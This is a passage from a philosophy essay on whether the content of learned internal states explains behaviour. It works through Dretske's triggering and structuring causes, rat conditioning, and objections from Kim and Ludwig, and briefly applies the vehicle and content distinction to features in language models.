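# Content, causal role and the explanation of behaviour in learned systems, from animal learning to language model features

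## Content, causal role and what needs explaining

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske describes a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. The words she sings have meaning, but Dretske writes that "their meaning is irrelevant to their having this effect" (quoted in *Dretske and the causality of reasons*). The glass breaks because of the pitch and loudness of the sounds, so nonsense syllables sung at the same pitch and loudness would break it too.

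Philosophers of mind ask whether what an internal state represents makes a difference to behaviour. Through learning, people and animals acquire states that represent, for example, that the bar in the cage delivers food or that the shop shuts at six. Everyday explanations of behaviour cite what these states represent, as when we say that someone is hurrying because she believes the shop shuts at six. If the meaning of her belief is as irrelevant to her hurrying as the meaning of a soprano's words is to the glass her voice shatters, then this explanation cites the wrong property of her state, and some physical property of it makes her move. Dretske wrote in a 1989 paper that if beliefs and desires make no causal difference to behaviour, he could not see why they would be worth having, and that a theory on which meaning is causally irrelevant "can be rejected at the outset". These remarks don't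 yet show that meaning makes a difference to behaviour.

### Vehicle, content and causal role

A dog has learned what the jingle of its lead means. For months its owner has lifted the lead off the hook before every walk, and the dog got out sooner on days when it came straight to the door. Now the jingle sets off a pattern of activity in the dog's brain, and the dog runs to the door.

The *vehicle* is the physical or computational state that carries a content. In the dog, it is the pattern of firing. The *content* is what that state represents, and the state can be right or wrong because it has one. The dog's state represents, roughly, that a walk is coming. The *causal role* is what typically causes the state and what the state causes in turn. Here the jingle causes the state, and the state causes the dog to run to the door.

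Each of these can be described without the other two. A physiologist with electrodes could record the firing of each cell and know nothing about walks. The owner who says "he thinks we're going out" gives the content and may never have heard of neurons. A neighbour watching through the window could work out that the jingle puts the dog into some state that sends it to the door, without knowing what the state is made of or whether it represents a walk, the lead, or the owner getting up.

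The three can also vary separately, at least up to a point. Another dog might represent the coming walk with different cells. An old dog that hates rain might represent the same walk and creep under the table, because what a state does depends on what else the animal wants. It is much harder to say whether two states could have exactly the same causal role and still differ in content, and a good deal of the disagreement about learned states depends on the answer.

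The definition requires that content can be right or wrong, which distinguishes it from mere evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a patient, Colleen, whose spots mean measles only if she has measles, just as smoke in a forest means fire only if something is burning. The sentence "Colleen currently has measles", by contrast, means the same thing even when she is well. The dependable link between spots and measles is an example of *indication*, in which a state is evidence of a condition and cannot be false. The dog's state can be false, because the dog represents a walk even when the owner has lifted the lead down only to wipe the hook.

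### Why content looks idle

The dog's legs are moved by muscles, motor nerves and brain, which are all inside the dog and active at that moment, but content seems to depend on things that lie elsewhere. The same firing pattern in a dog from a house where the jingle always came before a bath would presumably stand for a bath. Philosophers call this view externalism, on which what a state represents depends partly on its relations to the surroundings and the past, and not only on its inner make-up. Crane (1992), in *Mental Causation and Mental Reality*, states the resulting worry. A thought about Chicago relates the thinker to Chicago, and it would take something like magic for that relation to be directly responsible for what he does in London.

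Dretske compared this to putting a quarter into a vending machine, an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* retells. The coin counts as a quarter because it came from a United States mint, but the machine responds only to its size, weight and shape, so a decent counterfeit would work as well. Lalor (1997), in *It Is What You Think*, discusses another of Dretske's examples, in which a brick from Hoboken breaks a window. Where the brick was made has nothing to do with why the window broke.

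The test in all these cases is whether the effect changes when the thing's history or surroundings change but its internal state stays the same. If it doesn't, the present state *screens off* the history. For example, someone who already knows the coin's size, weight and shape can't predict the machine's response any better by learning about the mint. The dog's behaviour also stays the same when only its history or surroundings change, so the content of its internal state isn't needed to predict what it does. In work published in 1978 and 1983, Stephen Stich drew the radical conclusion that content has no role in an explanatory psychology.

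The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one reply, which appeals to what would have happened otherwise. Lilian reaches out because she believes there is water in front of her, and she would not have reached without that belief. This is true even though her nerves produced all of the movement, because in her normal surroundings the brain state and the content occur together so reliably that she would not have lost one and kept the other. The point is fair, but it may not be enough to show that the content causes her to reach. A falling barometer and a coming storm also occur together reliably, but the barometer does not cause the storm.

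Another reply is that reasons may explain what people do without being causes of it in Dretske's sense. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* gives the example of a man who is about to cycle to a friend's house when his wife asks him to post a letter. "I was on my way to my friend" helps make sense of his posting the letter, although his wife's request moved him to do it. This counterexample is not very convincing, because she would not have asked if he had not been leaving, so the trip was an indirect cause. The example does show that people ask "why" for more than one purpose, and that an answer that suits one purpose may be useless for another.

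Lalor objects to the premise that behaviour is the product of what lies inside the agent. In his example, Theo wants briquets for his grill but could not say what they are made of. He finds a dealer in the phone book and buys whatever the dealer certifies as briquets. A record of Theo's finger movements would show little order, but his behaviour looks orderly when described in relation to briquets. The mechanism that produces this order includes the phone book and the dealer as well as Theo's brain. This makes a decent case that any account of what Theo is doing should include content, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim that nerves and muscles are enough to move his finger at each instant.

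The vending machine's makers could rely on size and weight because, as things stand, nearly everything with the size and weight of a quarter is a quarter. Lalor reports a similar argument by Colin Allen about banknotes, with some doubts about how far it applies. A forged bill buys as much as a real one, but if the police didn't stop most forgers, perhaps no bill would buy anything. Being genuine therefore matters a great deal to why coins and bills of that kind have the effects they have, even though it makes no difference to what a particular coin or bill does today.

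### Three things to explain

The argument that content is idle therefore bears on one question more than on others. About the dog, one can ask at least these:

- Why did it run to the door just then?
- Why does the jingle send this dog to the door at all, when the dog next door ignores it?
- Why does running to the door get it a walk on most days and nothing on some?

We can explain why the dog ran just then by citing the jingle and the chain of neural firing that followed. (Dretske calls an event that sets off a process on a particular occasion its *triggering cause*.) The vending machine comparison is strongest here, because the vehicle and the state of the nerves seem to settle everything. But it matters what exactly happened "just then". Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, points out that "my arm rose" and "I raised my arm" report different things, since an arm can rise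 without anyone raising it. Lalor, following Dretske, imagines two women running with the same movements, one away from a charging rhino and the other for an Olympic medal. We could fully explain their strides physiologically without knowing which woman is fleeing.

To explain why this dog has the disposition at all, we have to look at its past. During those months, the dog tended to be in a certain state when a walk was coming, and running to the door in that state was rewarded. Dretske uses the term *structuring cause* for whatever shaped the system so that this trigger has this effect rather than another, and his defence of content rests on it. It is hard to explain how the jingle came to control the dog's leg movements without mentioning its past relations to walks, even though those relations looked irrelevant to the movements. Whether they should be called content is a separate question.

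Success and failure also need explaining. The jingle, the firing and the run may be exactly alike on the day of the real walk and on the day when the owner only wipes the hook, with nothing inside the dog to distinguish the successful run from the failed one. The difference is whether a walk was coming, and therefore whether the dog's state was right. The philosopher Nicholas Shea, who builds on this point, proposes in *Naturalising Representational Content* to study content through models of information processing that already predict well in experimental psychology and neuroscience. Elsewhere Shea grants that properties of the vehicle, rather than its content, explain some behaviour, such as the effects of brain lesions or of priming (a nudge from a recent stimulus), but holds that misrepresentation explains failure. In Shea's example, people with delusions run into trouble partly because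 they get the world so badly wrong. A sceptic can answer that "the dog ran and no walk was coming" already explains the disappointment, without calling anything in the dog false.

Whether content explains behaviour may thus depend on which of these questions is being asked. Philosophers have a general strategy for dividing explanations in this way, on which different properties of a cause explain different properties of its effect. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a paperweight's shape explains the shape of the dent it leaves, but not why there is a dent. Similarly, the physical details of a belief might explain exactly how someone's arm goes up in the street, while its content explains the fact that she is hailing a cab. One objection is that if the physical details produce that particular arm movement in that setting, they seem to produce the cab-hailing too,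 which makes content's contribution redundant. Defenders of the strategy reply that this duplication is harmless because the two lines of causation are not independent.

### Three positions

One position is that content explains behaviour. On this view, a dog runs to the door because of what its internal state represents, and a full account of its neurons that left out that content would miss part of the explanation.

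According to a rival position, causal role explains behaviour and content is a gloss, a description that theorists add to help people follow the mechanism. On this view, the explanation would be less convenient without the gloss but equally complete.

The *interdependence view* holds that a single history gives a learned state both its content and its causal role. On this view, the months of jingles and walks made the dog's state about walks through the same process that made it send the dog to the door, so neither the content nor the role independently explains the other.

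In *Explaining representation*, Egan distinguishes the mathematical function that a cognitive mechanism computes from its "cognitive content", meaning the things in the world that a theorist takes it to represent, such as the edges of objects. In her view, outside facts help to fix the cognitive content, as do practical considerations and the task that the theorist wants to explain. This content is still useful, for example in showing that a theory addresses the capacity it was meant to explain, so the word "gloss" can sound more dismissive than it needs to. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience*, which defends content's explanatory role, reports Egan's argument for the practical part using a neural state that varies with the presence of faces, but equally with face-like shapes and with two dots above a curved line. On Egan's account, a researcher who writes "face" has picked the most intuitive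 of these to help the reader. The neighbour at the window had the same trouble choosing between the walk, the lead and the owner getting up. This kind of case threatens the claim that a state has one definite content more directly than the claim that content explains behaviour, but the two are connected. If nothing about the dog favours "walk" over "lead", it is hard to see how "walk" in particular could be the reason it runs.

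### Features of language models

The question raised by the dog also arises for language models, which are neural networks that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word. As a model processes a passage, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A *feature* is a direction or unit in these activations that researchers treat as standing for something, such as a place or a tone, and a *feature label* is their short description of its supposed content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* shows with examples from image models that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the network, such as a detector for floppy ears, and for something in the world or the picture, such as a dog's snout. The essay recommends using the philosophers' distinction between vehicle and content. The direction in the activations is then the vehicle, and the label describes the content.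 Suppose a model has a feature labelled "Lisbon". The model computes the next word by arithmetic on the activations, and the label appears nowhere in that arithmetic. Training gave the direction both its link to passages about Lisbon and its effect on what the model writes. So when a researcher explains a sentence about trams by saying that the Lisbon feature was active, the explanation might depend on what the feature represents, or only on how the direction affects the output, or it might just summarize what training had already settled.

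## Dretske's proposal that learning lets content explain behaviour

In *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske argues that content helps to explain behaviour because of what happens during learning. An internal state comes to cause a certain action because the state has occurred together with some condition in the world, and it acquires its content in the same process. If Dretske is right, someone who knew every nerve impulse behind a rat's bar press, but nothing about the rat's past, would still not know why a light makes this rat press the bar.

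Dretske wrote the book because neurophysiology seemed to leave nothing for reasons to explain. In his example, he walks to the kitchen because he wants a drink and thinks there is still a beer in the fridge. But impulses from his nervous system move his legs, so it seems that it must be "biology rather than psychology that explains why we do the things we do" (quoted in Lockery and Stich 1989, *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*). Dretske thought that people could not accept this without giving up the idea that they are agents who know why they act. He also wanted to keep the view that reasons are causes. Kim (1991), in *Dretske on how reasons explain behavior*, places him with the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that a reason explains an action by causing it. Dretske therefore had to find something about behaviour that content causally explains.

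### Behaviour and its causes

Dretske uses "behaviour" for the whole process in which an internal state, C, causes a bodily movement, M. When a rat presses a bar, the downward movement of its paw is the output of the behaviour. If an experimenter pushes the paw down, the bar still moves, but the rat hasn't pressed it, because the cause of the movement was outside the rat. The process can also extend beyond the body, so lifting a cup includes the upward movement of the cup as well as the arm.

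On this definition, asking why the rat pressed the bar means asking why C caused M. The question is ambiguous because it can ask for either a triggering cause or a structuring cause. Ludwig's example is his home thermostat, which turns on the heater when the temperature falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause of the heater's coming on. The structuring cause is whatever the installer did to connect the thermostat to the heater. If the installer had connected it to the washing machine, the same fall in temperature would have turned on the washing machine instead.

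Lockery and Stich describe a friend's garage door that opens by itself as the day warms up. A metal strip in the thermostat bends and closes a circuit, which sends current to the door's motor. A visitor could understand this mechanism and still wonder why anyone would connect a thermostat to a garage door. The friend may have wanted to cool the house, let the dog out or play a joke. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, gives the more familiar example of a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, but the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

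A structuring cause is an ordinary cause that acts earlier. Ludwig explains that a cause is structuring only relative to a particular effect and a condition that the effect depends on. The installer's movements triggered the wire's being in place, and they are also a structuring cause of the heater's coming on tonight, because without the wire the heater would not respond to the cold.

### How a state acquires content

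Dretske explains content in terms of indication. C indicates a condition F when C would not occur unless F did. Ludwig gives the strict version that Dretske adopted in reply to critics, on which the probability of F is one, given C and certain fixed background conditions. This is less demanding than it sounds, because C has to guarantee F only under those conditions. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, retells Dretske's example of a doorbell. The ringing indicates that someone is at the door if only visitors press the button, but not in a neighbourhood where animals regularly press doorbells. An animal's internal state can therefore indicate food in the animal's usual habitat even if it would be unreliable elsewhere.

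Indication is too common to be content and, unlike content, it cannot be false. An unusually wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew well in its fifth year, but the ring doesn't represent anything to the tree. Dretske therefore also requires that a state have the *function* of indicating F in order to represent F. The strip in a thermostat has such a function because an engineer connected it to the heater, and the engineer did so because the strip's curvature indicates the temperature. This explanation relies on what the engineer believes and wants, so it can't be the basic account of how beliefs explain anything. Dretske needed a case in which the fact that a state indicates something explains how it is wired, even though nobody chose the wiring.

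He found one in operant conditioning, learning in which an animal's actions bring it rewards. In Stich's description of a Skinner box, the experimenter closes a switch that turns on a light, and a second switch then connects the bar to the food dispenser. Pressing the bar does nothing when the light is off.

Before training, the light already produces an internal state C in the rat. C indicates that the light is on, but does not yet make the rat press the bar. (Lockery and Stich point out that the rat probably has many internal states that indicate the light.) Eventually the rat happens to press the bar. It gets food only if the light is on, and the food strengthens its tendency to press the bar when it is in the same state again.

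Because pressing brings food only when the light is on, C gains control over pressing during training. A state that indicated footsteps in the corridor would gain no such control unless the footsteps were correlated with the light. This process is recruitment, in which C becomes a cause of M because C indicates F, the light's being on. Once learning has recruited C, Dretske writes, "C acquires, thereby, the function of indicating F". C now represents that the light is on, and Dretske counts it as a belief, or at least a simple forerunner of one. He borrows from F. P. Ramsey and David Armstrong the idea that a belief is a map by which we steer.

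The state can now be wrong. Suppose the experimenter puts the trained rat in a dark box and produces C with an electrode. The rat presses and gets nothing. C no longer indicates the light, but it still has the function of indicating it, because past training gave it that function. C therefore misrepresents the box as lit.

Dretske explains why C came to cause pressing by what the rat wanted as well as by what C indicated. He identifies a basic desire for a result R with the tendency to form links between an indicator and a movement when the movement brings R. The rat's desire for food is, roughly, its tendency to learn movements that bring food.

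Lockery and Stich asked whether real nervous systems contain anything like this. Little was known at the time about how the brain carries out operant conditioning, so they turned to classical conditioning, in which reinforcement follows a stimulus whatever the animal does. The sea slug *Aplysia* pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. More than twenty sensory neurons respond to touch on the siphon and connect directly to motor neurons that move the gill. In experiments published in 1983, researchers paired the activity of one sensory neuron with a shock to the tail. The gill then responded more strongly to that neuron, but not to another they had not paired with the shock. Physiologists later traced the change to the connection between sensory and motor neurons.

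This fits Dretske's scheme well, because the connection that grew stronger belonged to the neuron that indicated the relevant touch. Learning in the slug strengthens an existing connection, whereas an electrician joins parts that were not connected before. Lockery and Stich seem right that this difference is harmless, since the question is why this connection grew stronger and not another. However, the slug is weaker evidence about the rat, because shocks make a slug withdraw its gill even without training, while food does not by itself make a rat press bars.

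Litch, in *Identity Conditions for Indicator State Types within Dretske's Theory of Psychological Content*, finds a gap at an earlier step. Reward can build a link between C and M only if C occurs many times, and Dretske does not say what makes states on different occasions count as the same C. If they must share the same firing pattern deep in the brain, the light probably doesn't produce that pattern reliably enough. At the sensory surface, the same input does produce the same state, but the rat hardly ever sees the light from exactly the same angle and in the same surroundings, so each state would occur too rarely for training to work. We could instead group states by whether they indicate the light. Litch objects that this is circular, because the theory was supposed to explain how a physical state comes to mean something about the light without first using the light to pick out the state.

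Litch believes that a connectionist model of conditioning, which uses a network of simple linked units, can supply the step that Dretske's theory needs but leaves out. An answer along these lines seems promising. If food strengthens certain connections, and many slightly different firing patterns pass through those connections, then the patterns belong together because of how they now move the paw. We can pick them out physically without mentioning the light.

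### What content explains, and why only learning will do

On Dretske's account, content explains why C causes M in this rat, but not why M occurred at a particular moment. The rat pressed the bar when it did because the light came on and set off a chain of events in its eyes, brain and muscles. Litch agrees with Dretske that content is irrelevant as a triggering cause, so the comparison with the vending machine holds for triggering. Once training has shaped the rat's brain, the brain's present state screens off what C used to indicate.

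The history matters if we start with the untrained rat. Litch asks what would have happened if C had indicated something else during training, such as a sound unrelated to food. The rat would have received different rewards while in C, and C would probably not cause pressing now. What C indicated therefore affected the wiring. This is a point about indication, though, and C gains its content only when it is recruited. Critics have asked how content could then explain the recruitment, or why it should be this content when C indicates so many other things.

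Dretske thinks that natural selection can't give content the same explanatory role. When a moth hears a bat, an internal state C indicates that a bat is near and causes a movement M, the moth's dive. Moths with this wiring survived because C indicated bats. This resembles the rat's case, but Dretske argues that selection explains why the moths alive today are ones in which C causes M, not why C causes M in any one of them. Each moth's genes built the link as it developed, and would have done so even if the moth had grown up in a laboratory with no bats.

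A choir that admits only people who can sing a certain high note works the same way. The audition explains why everyone in the choir can sing the note, but not why Maria can, since she could sing it before she applied. Learning is different because it changes an individual. A rat that at first lacks the link between C and pressing later acquires it, and this change depends on what C indicated during that rat's own life. Lockery and Stich mention a rat that presses when the light goes on and an identical twin that does not. A complete account of both rats' circuits would not explain why they differ, because the explanation depends on what happened to each rat.

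Litch notes that learned movements suit an animal's circumstances only if the animal tends to find good conditions pleasant and bad ones painful, a tendency that evolution produced. Evolution made food rewarding to rats, and training then determined which of this rat's states would control its paw.

The choir comparison may make selection look weaker than it is. An audition only picks among existing singers, whereas selection over many generations also affects which combinations of genes arise. If enough ancestors survived because their internal states indicated bats, that seems to help explain why this moth has the genes it has. Dretske could accept this and still insist that nothing the moth's state indicated during the moth's own life explains why that state causes diving. This distinguishes the moth from the rat, and the difference matters if, as Dretske wants, an explanation by reasons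 has to cite something about the individual who acts. It is less clear that the difference affects whether the moth's state has content.

### Kim's objection

Jaegwon Kim's objection starts from the principle that we should not accept two complete and independent explanations of the same event unless we are willing to say that it had two sufficient causes, like a death from two fatal shots. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* quotes him as calling this "a plausible general constraint" unless one takes explanations to be fictions or mere instruments.

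Dretske seems to satisfy the principle because he gives psychology and neurophysiology different things to explain. Neurophysiology explains why the paw went down just then, and content explains why C causes such movements in this rat. Kim replied that neurophysiology can explain why C causes them too. Each time food followed a press in the light, chemical changes in the rat's brain strengthened certain connections. A full list of these changes would explain how C came to cause pressing, apparently without mentioning what C represents. Ludwig endorses the objection and concludes that reasons still compete with neurophysiology even if we distinguish triggering from structuring causes. Maestrello (2013), in *An Argument for a Quasi-Dretskian Approach to Causal Explanation*, also examines Dretske's strategy in light of Kim's principle, and finds it flawed but still valuable for explaining certain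 events.

Dretske responded by narrowing his aim. Ludwig reports that, in his 1991 replies to critics, Dretske admitted that he had not clearly separated two worries. One is that neurophysiology leaves nothing for reasons to explain. The other, raised by externalism, is about how relations to things outside the head could affect what the body does. Dretske agreed that his account should mainly address the second. He can then accept a neural account of how the connections grew, so long as relations to the outside world made a difference to their growth.

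Ludwig thinks that this answer fits badly with the book. He argues that *Explaining Behavior* makes content depend on history only so that content can explain behaviour. If the real problem was that content depends on things outside the head, then Dretske created the problem himself by choosing a theory on which it does. This is a fair criticism of how the book argues, but many philosophers are externalists for other reasons. They have the second worry whatever Dretske's reasons were, and his account still addresses it.

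Kim's principle also applies only to independent explanations, and the explanations in the rat's case don't seem to be independent. The connections grew because C and food kept coinciding after a press. They kept coinciding because C accompanied the light and the experimenter had tied the food to the light. A list of chemical changes would include the effect of each coincidence, but would make it look like luck that the coincidences continued for weeks. To explain why they continued, we have to mention what C indicated. So indication can be part of the full explanation without competing with the chemistry. Kim could still reply that each chemical change had an immediate, sufficient physical cause. That is true, but it is also true of the wiring of Ludwig's thermostat, and it would be odd to conclude that the installer had nothing to do with that wiring.

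Ludwig prefers a different answer to Kim's objection. The solidity of his desk explains why his computer doesn't sink through it, and so do the electrostatic forces between the two surfaces. These explanations don't compete, because the desk's microstructure explains its solidity. Ludwig thinks reasons should be related to neurophysiology in a similar way, though he admits that someone still has to work out what the relation is and whether reasons could stand in it. If they could, Dretske would not need separate questions for psychology and neurophysiology to protect reasons from the objection.

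### When the same belief leads to different acts

Suppose Anna believes a colleague has insulted her. If she is timid she may do nothing, and if she is quick-tempered she may insult him back or start planning to embarrass him in public. Next week the same belief might lead her to act differently because by then she wants a favour from him. Ludwig gives this example, without the name, and calls the phenomenon the plasticity of behaviour. A belief produces action only together with other beliefs and desires, so we can predict almost nothing about what Anna will do from this belief alone.

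This is awkward for an account on which a state gets its content when learning recruits it to cause a certain movement. If learning recruited C to cause M, C's content might explain why C causes M, but not why C causes some other movement, M′, when Anna's desires have changed. Most of what people do because of a belief is of this second kind. However broadly we describe a kind of behaviour, a belief will cause it only when suitable other states are present. Ludwig stresses that this objection is different from the complaint that one can tie one's shoes in several ways. We could define M as whatever a belief with this content causes, but then we would have to know the content before we could say what learning had recruited C to do.

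Even the rat shows some of this. A trained rat that has just eaten its fill may ignore the light, although it still sees it. Dretske can deal with this by saying that C causes pressing only when the rat is hungry. This is a small change because there is still only one kind of movement to explain, whereas Anna's belief is not for any one movement.

Ludwig considers a repair in which learning recruits C for a flexible role. C would then cause different movements depending on which other states are present, and its content would explain why it plays that role. Ludwig thinks this fails because simple reinforcement could no longer be the model for how recruitment works. In the rat's case, food strengthens the link between C and the movement that brought the food. In the repaired account, reward would have to give C a role in producing many movements, most of which the animal did not make while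 it was learning. Ludwig also asks how reward could fit that role to the particular distant condition C indicates, when the reward mechanism responds only to what reaches the animal's nerves.

The last point seems too strong, since it would apply to the simple rat as well. The mechanism that strengthens connections in the rat responds to food and doesn't need to detect the relation between C and the lamp, because the box delivers food only when the lamp is on. A more flexible role could arise in a similar way. A box could be set up so that, while the lamp is on, a bar gives food, a chain gives water and one part of the floor gives a shock. A rat that used C in deciding among all of these would do better than a rat that used a state unrelated to the lamp. The fact that C indicates the lamp is on would then help to explain why the rat came to use C whatever its goal.

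Ludwig's other point is harder to answer. Suppose this rat is, for the first time, both thirsty and frightened, and it does something sensible that it has never done before. No past reward strengthened a link to that movement, so explaining it requires an account of how the rat combines its beliefs and desires in a way that suits their contents. Conditioning, as Dretske describes it, does not provide that account. Under the repair, content therefore explains why C influences the animal's choices at all, but explaining the choices themselves requires a theory of planning that Dretske does not provide.

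*Content, intention, and explanation* raises a related difficulty about longer sequences of behaviour. Even if Dretske's theory explains individual acts, some sequences form a coherent whole because each act contributes to the same goal. Suppose a man checks a timetable, packs a bag and orders a taxi in order to catch a train. Three links learned on separate occasions could explain each act alone, but they wouldn't explain why he does all three this morning and in this order.

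### Single acts

In an everyday example from Ludwig, someone asks a woman why she opened the window, and she answers that she wanted some fresh air and thought opening it would help. She is explaining a single act from a moment ago, but on Dretske's view her answer would have to concern a learning process that took place long before. Ludwig finds it implausible that people who ask such questions want to know about that process, and adds that we would explain the act in the same way if she had existed for only five minutes.

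Dretske has a reasonable reply for simple cases. If we know why C causes pressing in this rat, we know something about today's press, because it is a case of C causing pressing. The light explains why the rat pressed at four minutes past ten and not earlier, and the training explains why it pressed when the light came on instead of, say, washing its face. The woman at the window is a harder case, since she may be acting on a combination of beliefs and desires that she has never had before. Her case raises both the complaint about single acts and the problem of plasticity, because a learned link can explain its own instances, but much of what people do is not an instance of any link they have learned.

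Figdor (2003), in *Can mental representations be triggering causes?*, reports that critics widely thought this did not answer their question. They wanted to know how content plays a causal role each time a mental state produces a movement, and Dretske had explained why states of one type cause movements of one type. Figdor proposes to answer the critics using parts of Dretske's own theory. Dretske holds a non-reductive view of behaviour, on which pressing a bar is more than the paw's movement. Figdor argues that the same view can be extended to states with content, and that content then has the causal role in single cases that the critics wanted. *Mental Contents in a World of Causes* also argues, against Dretske, that contents can be triggering causes. In his 2004 paper, Dretske still held that representational facts are structuring causes and that biological events are the triggering causes.

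The woman at the window seems to be talking about something closer to content that triggers behaviour. But this proposal faces the vending machine problem again. If a state with the same firing pattern and a different history would have moved the paw just as well, content does not seem to have triggered the movement. One might reply that content triggers the behaviour, and that the same movement with a different history would have been different behaviour. A critic could object that content then makes a difference to the effect only because we have described the effect in a way that already includes content.

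## Objections that something other than content forged the learned link

On Dretske's account, the rat's internal state C indicated the light from the start, but represented it only once training had made C a cause of pressing the bar. In a passage that Lockery and Stich quote, Dretske writes that C acquires its meaning "at the very moment when" the fact that it indicates the light begins to explain what the rat does. By then C already causes pressing, so C seems to acquire its content too late for that content to have helped make it a cause.

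### The timing objection

Ludwig regards this as a deeper difficulty for Dretske than the plasticity of behaviour. Applied to the rat, his argument runs as follows:

1. A structuring cause of the rat's pressing explains why C came to cause pressing.
2. According to Dretske, C came to cause pressing because C indicated that the light was on.
3. C has the function of indicating the light only if C came to cause pressing for that reason.
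4. So whenever C has this function, C already causes pressing.
5. So the fact that C has this function does not explain why C causes pressing.

For Dretske, to represent the light is to have the function of indicating it, so the conclusion applies to content. He can't easily reject a premise either, because the first three steps all come from his own theory.

Suppose a hotel hires Rosa as its night porter because she speaks Portuguese. She could speak it long before she applied, but she became the person the hotel hired for her Portuguese only when she got the job. So it would be odd to say that she got the job because she is that person. C's past indication of the light is like Rosa's Portuguese, and C's content is like her being the person the hotel hired for it.

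The example also shows a problem besides timing. The description "the person the hotel hired for her Portuguese" already includes the fact that the hotel hired her, which is what we wanted to explain. Ludwig makes the same objection about C. C's content consists partly in the fact that C came to cause a movement, and repeating that fact can't explain why it happened, even if we add that it happened for a certain reason.

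### Ludwig's derivation and dilemma

Ludwig then tries to show that explanations by content become nonsense when we write out Dretske's definition. By that definition, C represents that the light is on if and only if C came to cause some bodily movement because C indicated that the light was on. Ludwig substitutes the definition for the last part of the claim that C causes pressing because C represents that the light is on. Simplified, the claim becomes that C causes pressing because C causes some bodily movement because C indicated that the light was on.

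Ludwig gives the parts of this sentence letters:

- A: C causes pressing.
- B: C causes some bodily movement.
- D: C indicated that the light was on.
- E: B is true because D is true.

He then reasons in five steps:

1. Whatever explains A also explains B.
2. E explains A. (This is Dretske's account, with the definition written out.)
3. So E explains B.
4. E is the fact that D explains B.
5. So the fact that D explains B is what explains B.

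Ludwig calls the last line nonsense. If it were true, D would explain B. But he argues that if D explains B, the fact that D explains B does not itself explain B. The last line would therefore be false if it were true, so it is false. He thinks Dretske has confused two levels of fact. If a spark started a fire, the spark explains the fire. That the spark explains the fire is a further fact, and this further fact did not start the fire.

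The step from "D explains B" to "the fact that D explains B does not explain B" needs support, because one thing can have several explanations. A spark and dry grass, for example, may both help to explain a fire. But Ludwig can support the step by appealing to circularity. D can't explain B unless B is true, so the fact that D explains B includes B. If that fact explained B, then B would be part of its own explanation.

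Line 1 is easier to attack, because an explanation of a specific fact need not explain the more general fact that it entails. Suppose a man eats an apple because only apples are left in the bowl, and eats something because he is hungry. "He eats an apple" entails "he eats something", just as "C causes pressing" entails "C causes some bodily movement". But the fact that only apples are left doesn't explain why he eats something, since he would leave the apples alone if he weren't hungry.

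Ludwig could answer that a full explanation of the man's eating an apple would mention his hunger too, and that this would explain his eating something. That reply saves the principle by restricting it to full explanations. But then line 2 would have to make content the full explanation of why C causes pressing, and Dretske never claimed that, since he also cites the rat's desire for food. Dretske's question is also much like the one about the apple, because he wants to know why C causes this movement and not another.

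So the derivation fails as it stands, but that doesn't help Dretske much. The fact that only apples are left at least explains why the man eats an apple and not a pear. But E refers only to "some bodily movement", so it would be equally true of a rat whose state C had come to make it wash its face. Ludwig notes separately that E therefore can't explain why C causes pressing in particular.

Dretske could fix this by including pressing in the definition, so that C represents the light if and only if C came to cause pressing because it indicated the light. The explanation would then be "C causes pressing because C causes pressing because it indicated the light", which is circular. Showing the circularity doesn't require line 1, and neither does the timing objection, which relies only on Dretske's definition and the order of events in the Skinner box.

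If Dretske instead dropped the explanatory part of the definition, C would represent that the light is on simply because C indicated it in the past. That fact could explain the link, because it held before C caused any pressing. But almost anything that has lasted for a while has indicated something. A puddle has indicated rain, and a worn stair has indicated that people climbed it, so both would have content. Ludwig concludes that either the definition of content includes an explanatory relation, and then content has the wrong form to explain behaviour, or it does not, and then nearly everything has content.

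### What content might still explain

Dretske replied to the timing objection in a comment on an early version of Ludwig's paper at a 1991 conference. Ludwig reports him as saying that C's representational properties didn't cause the link, but are still relevant to explaining it because they point to the properties that did.

Rosa's friends may say that her best qualification got her the job. Her Portuguese counts as a qualification for this job only because the hotel wanted a porter who spoke it. The friends are still right, because "her best qualification" refers to her Portuguese, which did get her the job. Similarly, someone who says that the rat presses because C represents the light may be referring to the fact that C indicated the light during training, and that fact did help to build the link. This also suggests a way to avoid both horns of Ludwig's dilemma. The explanatory relation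 could settle which past indications count as content without being part of what does the explaining.

Ludwig finds the reply implausible. He asks why we would mention content at all, if it is only a pointer, instead of citing what C used to indicate. A decent answer is that C indicated many things during training, most of which had nothing to do with the food. If we say only that C came to cause pressing because of something it indicated, we haven't said which thing mattered. The content is supposed to identify that thing.

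Ludwig also objects that the reply gives up Dretske's project of showing how reasons can be causally relevant to behaviour. If content only points to what was causally relevant, it wasn't causally relevant itself. This seems right. The pointer reply explains why citing content is informative, but it still implies that past indication made the difference.

A defender of Dretske might use content to explain why the link lasts rather than why it formed. Suppose that C begins to cause pressing in the second week of training and still causes it in the eighth. By then C has had its content for a long time, so the content could help to explain why C still causes pressing. Ludwig's derivation omits this possibility. He reads "recruited" as "came to cause and now causes" and then shortens this to "causes", but the reason a habit continues can differ from the reason it began.

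This maintenance reply avoids the timing problem, but it is much less clear that content maintains the link. Suppose that in the third week an injury makes C occur at random. C still has the function of indicating the light, but many of the rat's presses now bring no food, and the link will probably weaken. Early in training, C had no content, yet the link grew stronger. In both cases, the food depends on whether C occurs with the light, whatever C's function is.

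Things would be different if something in the rat's surroundings took account of C's function. The hotel manager may keep Rosa on through a quiet winter because she is the porter hired for the Portuguese guests. Her position then helps to explain why she still has the job, because the manager knows about it and acts on it. An engineer may replace a worn strip in a thermostat because the strip is supposed to indicate the temperature. Nobody acts on C's function in this way, and the experimenter may not even know that C exists.

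The defender could instead say that the link lasted because C was usually *true*, since the light was usually on when C occurred. Only a state with content can be true, so this seems to bring content back into the explanation. But a critic will answer that the light being on was enough to make the link last, and that calling C true adds nothing. The dispute then shifts from when C acquired its content to whether content explains success.

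### Too many things for the state to represent

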